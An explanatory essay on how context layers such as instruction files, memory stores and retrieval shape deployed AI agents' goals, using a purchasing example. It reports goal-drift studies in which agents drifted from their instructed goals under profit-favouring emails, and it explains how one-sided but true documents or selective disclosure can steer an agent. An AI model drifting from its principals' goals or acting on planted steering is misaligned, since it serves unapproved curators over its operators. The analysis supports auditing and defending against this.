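# How Curated Context Shapes the Goals of Deployed AI Agents

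## What a context layer is and how it reaches an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out with tools such as a search engine, a file editor or a payment system. At every step the model works from text called its context. The user who assigns the work usually writes very little of it. Colleagues, other departments, software vendors, other programs and the model itself write the rest, which includes reference documents, standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and summaries. Any person, team or program that writes, selects, ranks, condenses or deletes this material is a curator. Curated text changes what an agent knows and may also change the goals it pursues. If it does, curators help set an agent's goals after a company has put it to work.

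At a hypothetical manufacturing company, a buyer asks an AI purchasing agent to choose the cheapest reliable supplier for a part. The company is the agent's operator, the organisation that sets it up and runs it, and the buyer is its user. Together with the model's developer, they are the agent's principals, the parties whose instructions it ought to follow. Before it answers, the agent reads the procurement team's supplier wiki, the operations team's memory store of notes from past purchases, and the finance team's policy file. The buyer wrote none of these and may never have opened them. The instruction doesn't define "reliable", so the agent has to get the meaning from elsewhere.

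### A model that keeps nothing between calls

Anthropic's 2025 guide, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The surrounding software fills the context with text, and the model continues that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When the continuation contains a specially marked request for a tool, the software runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text.

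The model itself does not change during this process. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) points out that each call is independent of the one before, so the context has to contain whatever the next decision depends on. On the fortieth step of a purchase, the model has access to the first thirty-nine only because the software has included a record of them in the context again. When the session ends, that record is lost unless something outside the model has stored it.

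Peleg Pelc and colleagues say a context commonly holds general instructions, the available tools, the history of past turns and their results, the state of the environment, text from long-term memory, and often the agent's current goals, subgoals, plans and reminders. The goals, subgoals, plans and reminders matter most here because, although training leaves dispositions in a model, the particular task an agent is working on is one passage of text among others in its context.

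A little notation makes the point sharper. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write an agent's choice as

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

where aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is what the agent observes, mₜ is text drawn from memory and Q is the task specification. The policy π, in practice mostly the language model, turns these inputs into an action. The remembered text comes from a second step, mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q), in which a retrieval procedure R picks something out of the whole memory Mₜ in the light of the observation and the task. Q has a slot of its own, and the survey generally treats it as fixed for the length of a task. That is a convenient idealisation. In a running agent all three inputs reach the model as stretches of one long text, and nothing in the formula stops mₜ from containing sentences about what to aim for.

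The software cannot supply everything a company has written, so a person or program has to choose what to include. Many current Claude models accept a context of one million tokens, according to Anthropic, but a large organisation's documents can exceed even that. Models also recall material less accurately as the context grows. Anthropic's guide attributes this partly to the models' design, which relates every token to every other, so that n tokens produce n² relations.

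Little of the assembled context comes from the user. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes an illustrative session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which about 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything. Of these, 4,200 are Anthropic's core instructions, 1,800 are the project team's instructions, 680 are the agent's own notes from earlier sessions, and the rest are smaller items. The user's request adds 45 tokens. The project's instructions alone are 40 times as long as the request, though length doesn't determine influence, and a short request can govern everything that follows.

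### The stores behind the context

Practitioners use the names for these materials loosely, so this section defines them. The *system prompt* is text that the developer or operator puts at the start of the context, covering general behaviour and the use of tools. An *instruction file* is a plain text file of standing directions that the software loads for any agent working in a given location. Claude Code uses its own format, CLAUDE.md, and many projects also keep an AGENTS.md for other coding agents.

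A *knowledge base* is a collection of documents, such as the supplier wiki, that provides text for an agent's context. *Retrieval* selects stored text for the context, usually by its similarity to the task. A *memory store* keeps text from earlier sessions for reuse in later ones. Hu and colleagues distinguish a knowledge base, which is a fairly static outside source, from memory, which builds up through the agent's own interactions with its environment.

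Products blur the line between memory and knowledge bases. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service in which a memory store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. An operator can attach up to eight stores to a session, make each one read-only or writable, and add reference material to a store before any agent has run. A store that people have filled by hand and made read-only is effectively a knowledge base.

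A *skill* is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The format comes from Agent Skills, an open standard that Anthropic originally developed. *Compiled context* is the general term for text that a person or program has condensed in advance from larger sources. It includes summaries, playbooks and most instruction files. Compiled context saves space, but an agent reading the short version cannot tell what was left out.

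### Five routes into the context

Text from these stores reaches the agent by different routes, which affect who can write it and whether the user notices it. The last column below mostly follows Claude Code, because Anthropic's walkthrough marks whether each item appears on the user's screen, but other products differ.

| Route | Typical text | Usual writer | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
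| In full at the start | System prompt, main instruction files, index of the agent's notes | Developer, operator, project team or user; the agent for its notes | Nothing by default |
| On opening a folder | Rules for that folder or type of file | The team in charge of the folder | A one-line notice |
| By similarity search | Passages from a knowledge base or memory store | The documents' authors, with a program doing the ranking | Depends on the product |
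| Opened by the agent | Files, web pages, skills, stored memories | Anyone able to write where the agent looks | The name of the file, seldom its contents |
| Carried over as a summary | A condensed conversation, a helper agent's report | A model | A notice or a one-line entry |

Several parties share the first route. Claude Code has four levels of instruction file: one that an IT department sets for the whole organisation, one that users write for all their own projects, one that a team shares for a single project, and one that a user keeps private for a single project. The software joins them into one text, and no file overrides another. Anthropic warns that if two of them conflict, the model may follow either. Individual developers can exclude other people's files but not the organisation-wide one. The contents are guidance at every level, so an organisation that wants a hard limit has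 to put it in software settings, which apply whatever the model decides.

Rules for a single folder enter the context only when the agent works on a file there. In a large shared codebase, an agent can therefore pick up instructions from a team the user has never dealt with. Claude Code has a setting for skipping such files. In the purchasing case, a folder for overseas suppliers might have its own rules, which the agent would see only if its task involved files in that folder.

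A rule may also never reach the agent. Zhang and colleagues set nine tasks, each depending on one written rule, and delivered the same rules in eight ways, with four runs of each. When the rules were in a file called CLAUDE.md, Claude Code obeyed eight of the nine in every run. When the researchers renamed the file AGENTS.md, it obeyed only two of the nine in every run and failed three of the others every time, because the version they tested ignored files of that name. A curator in that position would have written a good rule and had no sign that the agent never received it. Current versions read AGENTS.md by default if a project has no CLAUDE.md.

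Similarity search adds a different kind of uncertainty. The usual method converts every stored passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. It then converts the current request the same way and returns the closest matches. Whoever writes the documents controls what there is to find, but the ranking program determines which passages the agent reads, and a differently worded request can bring up different ones. Zhang and colleagues tested three memory systems on groups of related coding tasks that needed the same past records. With the best system, 79% of the shared material came up in the first search of every related task, compared with 58% for the worst. They also object that current memory systems don't record what they return, so nobody can later reconstruct what an agent had read when it went wrong.

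Badly chosen context can be worse than none. In the same paper, agents writing code for the Torch software library passed 75.6% of tasks with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation, and 37.8% with documentation only for other versions. The documentation affected what the agents knew but, as far as anyone can tell, did not change their aim.

On the fourth route, the agent fetches context itself. It holds lightweight pointers (file paths, saved queries, web links) and uses file names, folder structure and dates to judge what to open. Skills work this way. The agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and it reads the full directions when a task seems to match, so whoever writes the description has considerable influence over whether the directions ever enter the context. Memory stores in Anthropic's service work similarly. The software adds a note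 to the system prompt with each store's name, location and description, plus any instructions the operator has attached, and the agent then chooses which files to open. This route has the widest range of authors, since an agent that can search the web may take in text from strangers.

The last kind of context is a summary written by a model. When a long session nears the context limit, the software asks a model to condense the conversation, then starts again from the condensed version. Engineers call this compaction. In Claude Code, the system prompt and the project's main instruction file come back word for word, but rules that loaded with a folder disappear until the agent touches a matching file again. The user's original request, by contrast, survives only as part of the summary, so after a long enough session the model may be working from a paraphrase of its task.

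In Anthropic's illustrative session, the main agent hands some research to a helper agent. The helper starts with no record of the conversation and receives a task description that the main agent wrote, so even its stated goal, the objective put to it in words, is text that a model composed. The helper reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back 420 tokens. The user sees neither the full task description nor the files.

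### The enterprise idea: knowledge, expertise and norms

A context layer is the set of stores and rules, often shared by many agents, that determines which text reaches an agent. Companies that sell context-layer software have done much to popularize the term. One of its main promoters is Prukalpa Sankar, co-founder of the data company Atlan. In the conference talk *WTF Is the Context Layer?*, Sankar (2026) describes a context layer as shared infrastructure that turns a business's knowledge, expertise and norms into a form that many agents can use.

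The talk explains the three terms through Maya, a fictional data analyst at a burger chain. A franchise owner asks her why drive-through time is up this week. To answer, she needs knowledge of whether finance and operations define drive-through time differently, and of when the week begins and in which time zone. She needs the expertise to check first for seasonal weather and the effect of a recent product launch. She also needs norms, meaning a sense of who is asking and what sort of answer suits that person.

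According to Sankar, Atlan got the idea from its experience with its own agents. The company had built narrow agents, each with its own context. When it changed how it presented itself to customers, its marketing agents got the update, but the sales agent on its website kept pitching the old version. Atlan's marketing team then moved to a shared repository, where the best practitioner in each field contributes a skill that any agent can use. The team built about 300 skills and 40 agents in six months, though these figures don't measure how well the agents perform.

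SiliconANGLE's *Enterprise context layer in focus as enterprises scale AI* (2026), which covers a conference held by the data company Snowflake, makes a larger claim. It presents the context layer as a source of competitive advantage that now matters more than the underlying models. Such trade claims deserve the usual skepticism, but context layers do exist, and a company can have one without buying anything. If its agents read from the same wiki and instruction files, it already has a context layer, even if nobody is in charge of it.

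The norms in the vendors' definition are already statements about what to pursue, though vendors seldom discuss this. Maya's norm is a mild one about the scope of an answer, but a purchasing department's norms might include a preference for local firms or for suppliers under an existing contract. Such a preference ranks outcomes, which is much of what a goal does. Sankar similarly argues in closing that a support agent at American Express should not be interchangeable with one at Amazon, because each should embody its own company's practices, culture and norms. A customer who buys a context layer on those terms is partly paying to change what its agents pursue.

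The other two categories can also shape an agent's goals. Sankar's repository includes definitions of business measures, such as what counts as a qualified lead, meaning a potential customer worth a salesperson's time. That definition is knowledge, but it also sets the target for an agent instructed to bring in more qualified leads. In another of Sankar's examples, a shared skill about competitors feeds one about market positioning, which feeds the crib sheet for sales calls. Editing the first skill can therefore change what a sales agent argues, even if nobody changes that agent's own instructions.

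In the purchasing case, norms belong in the policy file, and the buyer would expect to find preferences there. The wiki is supposed to hold facts. But if its page on supplier ratings defines a reliable supplier as one that has passed the procurement team's own audit, that definition determines which suppliers the agent will consider. The people who wrote the page may never have thought they were instructing the agent.

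## What counts as an agent's goal, and four ways context can change it

A wiki page that defines "reliable" might change the purchasing agent's goal, or it might only change what the agent knows about suppliers. An observer can't tell which from the page alone, because the answer depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of "goal" that the observer can check against behaviour.

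The purchasing agent's stated goal is to choose the cheapest reliable supplier. An agent's pursued goal is the objective that best explains its choices across varied situations. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) compared stated and pursued goals by having language models run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the model a goal, such as minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions, and the researchers then sent it emails and news articles that favoured profit. Because different stocks suited each aim, they could compare an agent's purchases with its instructions, and they measured some drift from the instructed goal in every model. They made no claims about the models' inner states.

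The situations have to vary because a single order from supplier B fits almost any objective, including low cost, punctuality and loyalty to B. A good candidate for the pursued goal also predicts what the agent does when prices, delays and suppliers change. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They count a system as goal-directed toward an objective to the extent that assuming it optimises that objective predicts its behaviour well. In their example, a mouse must go left or right to find cheese. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, compared with 0 for one that moves at random and 0.69 for one that always heads for the cheese. The score is the average gain in the log-probability of the mouse's moves over predicting them with a coin toss (−0.50 against −0.69 for the first mouse).

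A goal also differs from a belief. *Direction of Fit*, a philosophical reference article, gives a common way to distinguish beliefs from desires. A belief ought to fit the world, so contrary evidence is a reason to drop it, whereas an agent with a desire tries to make the world fit the desire. The agent's estimate that supplier A is late one time in five is therefore a belief, and its aversion to late deliveries is closer to a desire.

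Habits are harder to separate from goals, because both produce regular behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) discusses a woman who tends to stutter but has no desire to. To exclude such cases, many philosophers define a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions one believes will bring something about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Similarly, an agent that wants punctual deliveries will stop using supplier B if B becomes the late one, while an agent that merely has a habit of using B will keep using it.

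Finally, a pursued goal is a pattern in behaviour, and the text of an instruction doesn't guarantee that pattern. The instruction may never reach the agent, as with the renamed instruction file, or it may have only part of the intended effect.

### How supplier B can win the order

Decision theory has a standard model of choice in which the agent picks the action with the highest expected value:

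EV(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × V(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible result such as a late delivery, P is the probability the agent assigns to that result, and V is the value the agent places on it. The agent multiplies each probability by the matching value and adds the products.

The expected-value model can be useful even if language models don't carry out this sum, as long as their choices roughly follow it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this on medical diagnosis by asking four language models for the probability of an illness and, in a separate session, for a decision. In 9 of 16 combinations of language model and medical task, the decisions moved steadily in line with the stated probabilities, and only one combination clearly broke the pattern. The decisions also reflected some information that the stated probabilities left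 out, though not much for the strongest models. AI companies have since released stronger models, but the results give some reason to treat the expected-value model as a fair approximation.

In the purchasing case, all the values are costs, so the agent should choose the supplier with the lower expected cost. Supplier A charges 100 and is late with probability 0.2. Supplier B charges 110 and is late with probability 0.1. A late delivery costs 50.

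A: 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 110
B: 110 + 0.1 × 50 = 115

A wins by 5. B wins only if the cost of lateness times the difference in lateness rates exceeds 10, the difference in price. That product is currently 50 × 0.1 = 5.

Context can lead the agent to order from B by changing its beliefs. Suppose the knowledge base holds many reports of A's delays and hardly any of B's. Every report may be true, but the agent now estimates a 0.4 probability that A will be late. That raises A's expected cost to 120, so the agent chooses B at 115.

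Context can also change the weights the agent puts on outcomes. If a note in the policy file sets the cost of lateness at 150, A comes to 130 and B to 125. The agent's beliefs about delays are the same, but it gives lateness more weight.

Such notes may not have their full effect. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models explicit costs for missing an illness, raising a false alarm and declining to decide, then inferred from the models' decisions which costs they seemed to be using. The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but many fell short of the target or overshot it, and a minority moved the wrong way. An agent that reads "150" might therefore behave as though lateness cost 90 and still choose A, since it would choose B only if that figure were above 100.

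Third, context can change the set of options. If the approved list leaves out A, the agent orders from B at 115 even though its beliefs and weights haven't changed. The same happens if A never appears in any document the agent retrieves. With an explicit list, the agent could report that it had excluded a cheaper supplier, but it can't report a supplier it has never come across.

Precedent is the remaining route. A record of ten past orders from B might lead the agent to place an eleventh. The agent could be treating the record as evidence that B is good, or as a sign of what the company wants, and then precedent works through beliefs or weights. But a language model also tends to continue patterns in its context, and Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this contributes to drift. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect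 Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, handle repetition as a separate term. They score each action as

β × value + b × (1 if it repeats the last action, otherwise 0)

where β measures how closely choices follow value and b is the pull toward repetition. In the purchasing example, B wins if that pull is worth more than 5 units of cost. Without a separate term, an analyst could mistake a habit of ordering from B for a strong dislike of delays.

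### Telling a false belief from a new priority

The one-sided reports and the note about lateness lead the agent to place the same order. Cost times probability is 50 × 0.3 = 15 with the reports and 150 × 0.1 = 15 with the note, so B wins by 5 either way. An auditor who sees only the order cannot tell whether the agent has a false belief or a new priority. Yamin and colleagues ask for probabilities separately because a single choice fits many pairings of beliefs and costs.

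Giving the agent verified delay figures for both suppliers, while leaving the suspect text in place, shows which case applies. The misinformed agent corrects its delay estimate for A from 0.4 to 0.2 and returns to A, at 110 against 115 for B. The reweighted agent already had the right figures, so it stays with B, at 125 against 130 for A.

Staying with B does not prove that the agent has a new priority, however, because the approved list and the old orders can also keep it there. It helps to run a further trial in which B's verified lateness is 0.3 instead of 0.1. An agent that penalizes lateness heavily should now leave B, because B's total would be 155, compared with 130 for A.

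| Text in the context | Original comparison | Verified figures: A 0.2, B 0.1 | Changed figures: A 0.2, B 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided delay reports | A 120, B 115 | Chooses A | Chooses A |
| Note setting lateness at 150 | A 130, B 125 | Chooses B | Chooses A |
| Approved list without A | B is the only option | Chooses B | Chooses B |
| Ten past orders from B | A 110, B 115, with a pull toward B | Chooses B if it is copying | Chooses B if the pull exceeds 15 |

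Restoring A to the list, or removing the old orders, then separates the last two rows. These predictions are idealised because models choose with some randomness, so a real test needs repeated runs. In the logit model that Yamin and colleagues use, for example, an agent with a noise setting of 5 would place only about 73% of its orders with the cheaper supplier when the cost advantage is 5.

Of the four changes, only the note about lateness clearly alters the pursued goal. The reports and the list don't alter it, and the old orders do so only if the preference for B persists when circumstances change. But the company pays for B in all four cases, so a curator who wants B to get the business doesn't need to change the agent's goal. An embedded objective, meaning a tendency in the context to push choices toward an outcome that no principal has approved, can therefore work through any of the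 four changes.

The test works only if verified figures change the agent's beliefs and not its priorities, but in the diagnosis experiments they changed priorities too. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probability of illness, they first predicted the benefit assuming that the models' priorities would stay fixed. Those predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefit (−0.26). When the researchers allowed for changed priorities, the correlation rose to 0.75. Putting a probability in the prompt, even the model's own earlier estimate, made models less willing to defer a decision. A purchasing test therefore needs a second agent as a control, given the same verified figures but not the suspect text. If the control buys from A and the original agent still buys from B, the figures alone can't account for the difference.

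Asking an agent what it values is simpler but doesn't give dependable answers at this level of detail. In the same experiments, the costs that GPT-5 reported when using minimal reasoning accounted for 24% of its decisions, compared with 82% for the costs the researchers inferred from its behaviour. Arike and colleagues got more dependable answers to a coarser question. At the end of their simulations, the models that had drifted furthest were also the most likely to name the wrong goal. An agent may therefore be able to name its broad aim but not the cost it assigns to a late delivery.

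### Whether language models have goals at all

A sceptic could object that a language model has no goals. It continues text in ways that training has made likely, and people borrow the word "goal" from their own psychology. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives good evidence against taking a model's professed preferences at face value. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and a ranking fitted to their choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then did writing tasks in which the best entry would win funding for an outcome they had ranked either high or low. If the rankings worked as motives, the high-ranked outcomes should have produced better writing, but blind judges preferred that work 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. Simply urging the models to do well raised the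 corresponding figure to 76.8%.

Preferences can also vary with the setting. In standard allocation tasks, the three models Abels and colleagues tested valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own. In games with a scripted partner, the same models gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Explicit instructions about priorities affected play more reliably, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between intended and inferred priorities in the three games. But agents told to care only about the environment gave it 98% of the weight in one game and 42% in another.

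These results are evidence against the idea that a model brings one fixed set of desires to every task. They are consistent with the definition of a pursued goal, which concerns the model's choices, whatever produces them. If anything, the results make context more important, because in both studies direct instructions changed behaviour more reliably than the models' stated preferences predicted it.

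Some philosophers go further and say that such a system really has desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians? (2024)* sets out the interpretationist view, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. The purchasing case doesn't depend on that view. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an account that characterises desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, without requiring any particular feeling. A reader who rejects even this as an account of desire can still accept it as a description of what a pursued goal does. "Only text patterns" is a claim about mechanism, and it leaves open whether the pattern responds to better delay figures, which the buyer needs to know whatever the mechanism is.

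Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more damaging criticism of the definition itself in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer models the agent and its options. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) acknowledges a related problem, that rival theories of choice attribute the same decisions to different causes. An analyst who allows for distorted probabilities, as prospect theory does, might attribute a choice to misjudged risk when the expected-value model would attribute it to a dislike of delay.

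This seems right, and it means that an auditor can't infer an agent's one true goal from its orders. Comparisons are more reliable. If the auditor changes only one piece of context and keeps the agent, the task and the way of modelling choices the same, the resulting change in behaviour is informative, even though the description of the goal is still partly a matter of convention.

An agent's behaviour can also be misleading evidence of its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent can fail for lack of ability rather than lack of a goal, and that a system with a bad goal might behave well when doing so serves that goal. They therefore also train classifiers to extract information from a model's internal activity. In a grid maze, the classifiers recovered a rough map with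 the agent's position and its target. This method usefully supplements behavioural evidence, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually lacks.

### Notes that are half fact and half instruction

The same maze experiments included a case that is hard to classify under any definition of a goal. The agent had to reach a target square, and some mazes also contained a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. "Reach the target" explains most of this behaviour, and "collect keys" explains some of the rest. One way to judge how much the key matters is to measure how long a detour the agent will make for it. Taking a key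 on an equally short route requires no detour, so it is weak evidence of a goal.

The calculations also don't settle whether the note about lateness changed the agent's goal, because that depends on whether the goal in question is prompt delivery or low total cost. Suppose the finance team wrote 150 because it believed that a late part would stop the assembly line. The figure is then a factual estimate that may be wrong. An agent that aims to keep the company's total costs down would stay with B after seeing the verified delay figures, but would return to A on learning that a late delivery really costs 50. It prioritized punctuality because it believed lateness was more expensive than it is. An agent that stayed with B after both corrections would be treating punctuality as worth more than it saves. An auditor should therefore specify which goal is being tested before running the test.

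A note that B is a "trusted" supplier mixes the two more thoroughly, since it could be a report on B's record, a recommendation to use B, or both. If the agent takes the word only as information about B's punctuality, the note can at most lower the agent's estimate of B's chance of lateness to zero. B would then cost 110, the same as A, so a clear and repeated preference for B must come from something else. Perhaps the agent infers that A, which has no such label, is untrustworthy, or that B's parts are better. Or perhaps it takes "trusted" to mean that the company would like it to buy from B.

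Philosophers have long disagreed about states of this kind. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* mentions "besire" theorists, who challenge the view that motivation always requires a separate desire. On a related view, desiring something is the same as believing it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Lewis's argument that equating the two leads to inconsistency within a familiar form of decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires differently. Others have defended revised versions of this view, so the dispute doesn't settle how to classify "trusted".

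The behavioural test can still show how the word "trusted" affects a particular agent. Given verified records on punctuality and quality for both suppliers, the agent should go back to A if it took the word as information, but keep buying from B if it took it as a recommendation. A mixture of the two would appear as a partial shift back to A over many runs. A curator can also avoid the ambiguity by stating the claim and the priority in separate sentences, such as "B delivered 90 of its last 100 orders on time" and "Choose B unless it costs over 15 more". Someone can then check and correct the claim, and the company's managers can approve or reject the priority.

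## Steering by choosing which true documents the agent sees

Separating claims from priorities makes a document easier to check, but it doesn't help with documents the agent never receives. Suppose the procurement team's wiki contains only accurate, plainly worded reports, with no words like "trusted". A curator who decides which of those reports reach the purchasing agent can still affect what it buys, without giving it any instructions. Economists have worked out how much this kind of selection can influence a buyer who makes no mistakes, which gives a baseline for judging real agents.

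### A buyer who makes no mistakes

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether one person can change another's action only by controlling what the other learns, even if the other is fully rational and knows the first person's motive. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which investigations to run before a judge decides on guilt. The numbers in that example can also describe a purchase.

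A new supplier applies to the company. The agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that the supplier is suitable, and it places an order if that probability reaches 0.5. The curator wants an order every time. If the agent has no file to read, it never buys, because 0.3 is too low. If the curator discloses everything, the agent learns whether each supplier is suitable and buys only from the 30% that are.

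The curator does better by supplying a favourable file whenever the supplier is suitable, and 3 times in 7 when it isn't. Out of 100 suppliers, the 30 suitable ones all come with a favourable file, and so do 30 of the 70 unsuitable ones. On seeing such a file, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

P(suitable | favourable) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the agent to place an order, so it buys 60% of the time. The other 40 suppliers have unfavourable files, and the agent correctly rejects them. The statements in the favourable files can all be true. For example, an inspection would produce this pattern if it covered only the things that unsuitable suppliers often get right.

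Reading the files does not make the agent more accurate. Without them, it would reject all 100 suppliers and be right about 70. It is still right about only 70 after reading them, because it correctly approves the 30 suitable suppliers and correctly rejects 40 others. With full disclosure, it would have been right about all 100.

For a rational buyer, 60% is also the maximum. Its beliefs must average to the starting probability of 0.3, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint on the beliefs a curator can produce in a rational buyer. An agent that needs a belief of at least 0.5 to buy can therefore buy at most 0.3/0.5 of the time. If it needed 0.9, the maximum would be 0.3/0.9, or one in three, barely more than under full disclosure. An operator who can't vet every curator could therefore require stronger evidence before an agent spends money, though the agent would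 then also turn down some good suppliers whose evidence is honest but weak.

### Where real agents depart from the theory

The 60% figure depends on the assumptions that the curator sticks to a selection rule, that the agent knows the rule, and that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. All three are doubtful for deployed agents, some more than others.

A curator who sticks to the rule can't hide a result after seeing it. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of later work, gives some settings where this is realistic. A school's grading policy is public and covers many students, and American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. A context layer comes close if a fixed program selects the documents. A procurement officer who reads each report before deciding whether to upload it can still hide results.

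The agent's knowledge of the rule is the weakest of the three assumptions. Search results don't list what the search left out or what nobody uploaded. An agent that ignores these omissions can end up buying every time. Suppose 80% of the delivery reports on suitable suppliers are favourable, compared with 40% for unsuitable ones. Each favourable report, taken as a random draw, doubles the odds that the supplier is suitable. Two raise the odds from 0.3/0.7 to about 1.71, a probability of 0.63, and the agent buys. But if every supplier has at least two favourable reports in its record, the curator can supply two for each of them. The agent then buys from everyone, and 70% of its purchases are mistakes.

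An agent that knew the rule would learn nothing from those two reports, since every supplier comes with two. It would stay at 0.3 and never buy. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that an agent could work out the rule from the documents themselves. Under a mild condition, two different bodies of evidence can produce exactly the same visible documents while differing in what the selectors probably withheld, so closer reading wouldn't tell the agent which case it was in.

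*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) offers some evidence on whether language models update sensibly. Cheng and You had models try to persuade a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on debate topics, then asked 45 people to review 149 of the exchanges. The reviewers' judgments indicated that the small model's beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This falls far short of exact Bayesian reasoning, but it suggests that the theory has some value as an approximation. Cheng and You also trained an even smaller model by trial and error to persuade about as well as much larger ones. A program could presumably learn to select documents in the same way, so the skilled curator in the example needn't be a person.

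Wording causes another departure. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the theory, meaning language, such as a slogan, that is the same whatever the truth but changes the reader's starting beliefs. Suppose a warm introduction to the supplier directory raises the agent's starting probability from 0.3 to 0.4, while only 30% of suppliers are suitable. The curator can now supply a favourable file for two-thirds of the unsuitable suppliers, and the agent buys 77% of the time.

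The 60% figure is therefore probably too low for an unsuspecting agent. The theory is more useful for showing that an agent can be steered without being gullible, and that its assumptions about how the documents were selected can matter as much as what it reads.

### One-sided collections and the answers they produce

Experiments with language models have mostly used controversial questions, where true documents can support either side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 210 such questions on 42 topics. For each question, a search program passed the top five documents from a knowledge base to a model, which wrote a short answer. The researchers added one-sided documents to the knowledge base. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents, and after review the researchers judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources.

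Another model labelled each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1), and the average of these labels is the stance score. The researchers left out refusals, because counting them as zero would make a model that stopped answering look balanced. The table gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored +0.043 with no added documents.

| Added documents as a share of the for-and-against documents on a topic | Score when they support | Score when they oppose |
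|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means that supportive answers outnumbered opposed ones by 37 percentage points. The 18.9% is an average over topics and counts only documents that take a side. The additions made up less than 0.6% of the whole knowledge base of about 52,000 documents. Search concentrated the additions in what the model read. On average, they accounted for 1.7 of the five documents it read when they supported the position, and 1.4 when they opposed it. A curator can therefore influence one topic while leaving nearly all of a large collection unchanged.

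At the 18.9% level, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four more models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot. Supportive documents produced scores between +0.318 and +0.495. Opposing documents produced scores between −0.314 and −0.424 in three of the models, but only −0.095 in Google's Gemma 4 31B. The shifts look robust across models, but the researchers prompted every model to use only the retrieved documents. Some of the effect therefore comes from following that instruction, and an agent free to draw on its own knowledge might shift less.

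Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, had found a similar pattern with older models. They measured how far both the retrieved passages and the answers leaned to one side, using a continuous scale instead of three labels. Across 452 topics, the lean of the passages carried over into the answers of all three models tested: Llama 3, GPT-4.1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The effect was stronger on open-ended questions than on a set of mostly factual ones. An automated fact-checker rated the claims in the one-sided passages as better supported than those in ordinary passages, so a company that screens its knowledge base for falsehoods would not catch the one-sided passages.

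One-sidedness can also arise without anyone intending it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier benchmarks of ordinary search programs. In one, about 58.5% of what the programs retrieved took the supporting side. In the other, the results covered every perspective on a question in only 40% of cases.

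### Documents can also reduce a model's own bias

A balanced collection of documents can also reduce a lean the model already has. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested four small open models on 200 political questions with two possible answers each. A consistently liberal model would score −1 and a consistently conservative one +1. The knowledge base had equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.72 without documents and −0.25 with five. Qwen 2.5 7B went from −0.80 to −0.42.

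All four models leaned less when they had balanced documents to work from, at least on the questions they were willing to answer. The raw scores of the other two models moved the opposite way, from −0.10 to −0.135 for Gemma 2 9B and from −0.225 to −0.365 for Mistral 7B. But refusals did count as zero here, and without documents Gemma had refused 89% of the questions and Mistral 65.5%. When each score is divided by the share of questions answered, Gemma's lean falls from about −0.91 to −0.20, and Mistral's from −0.65 to −0.38.
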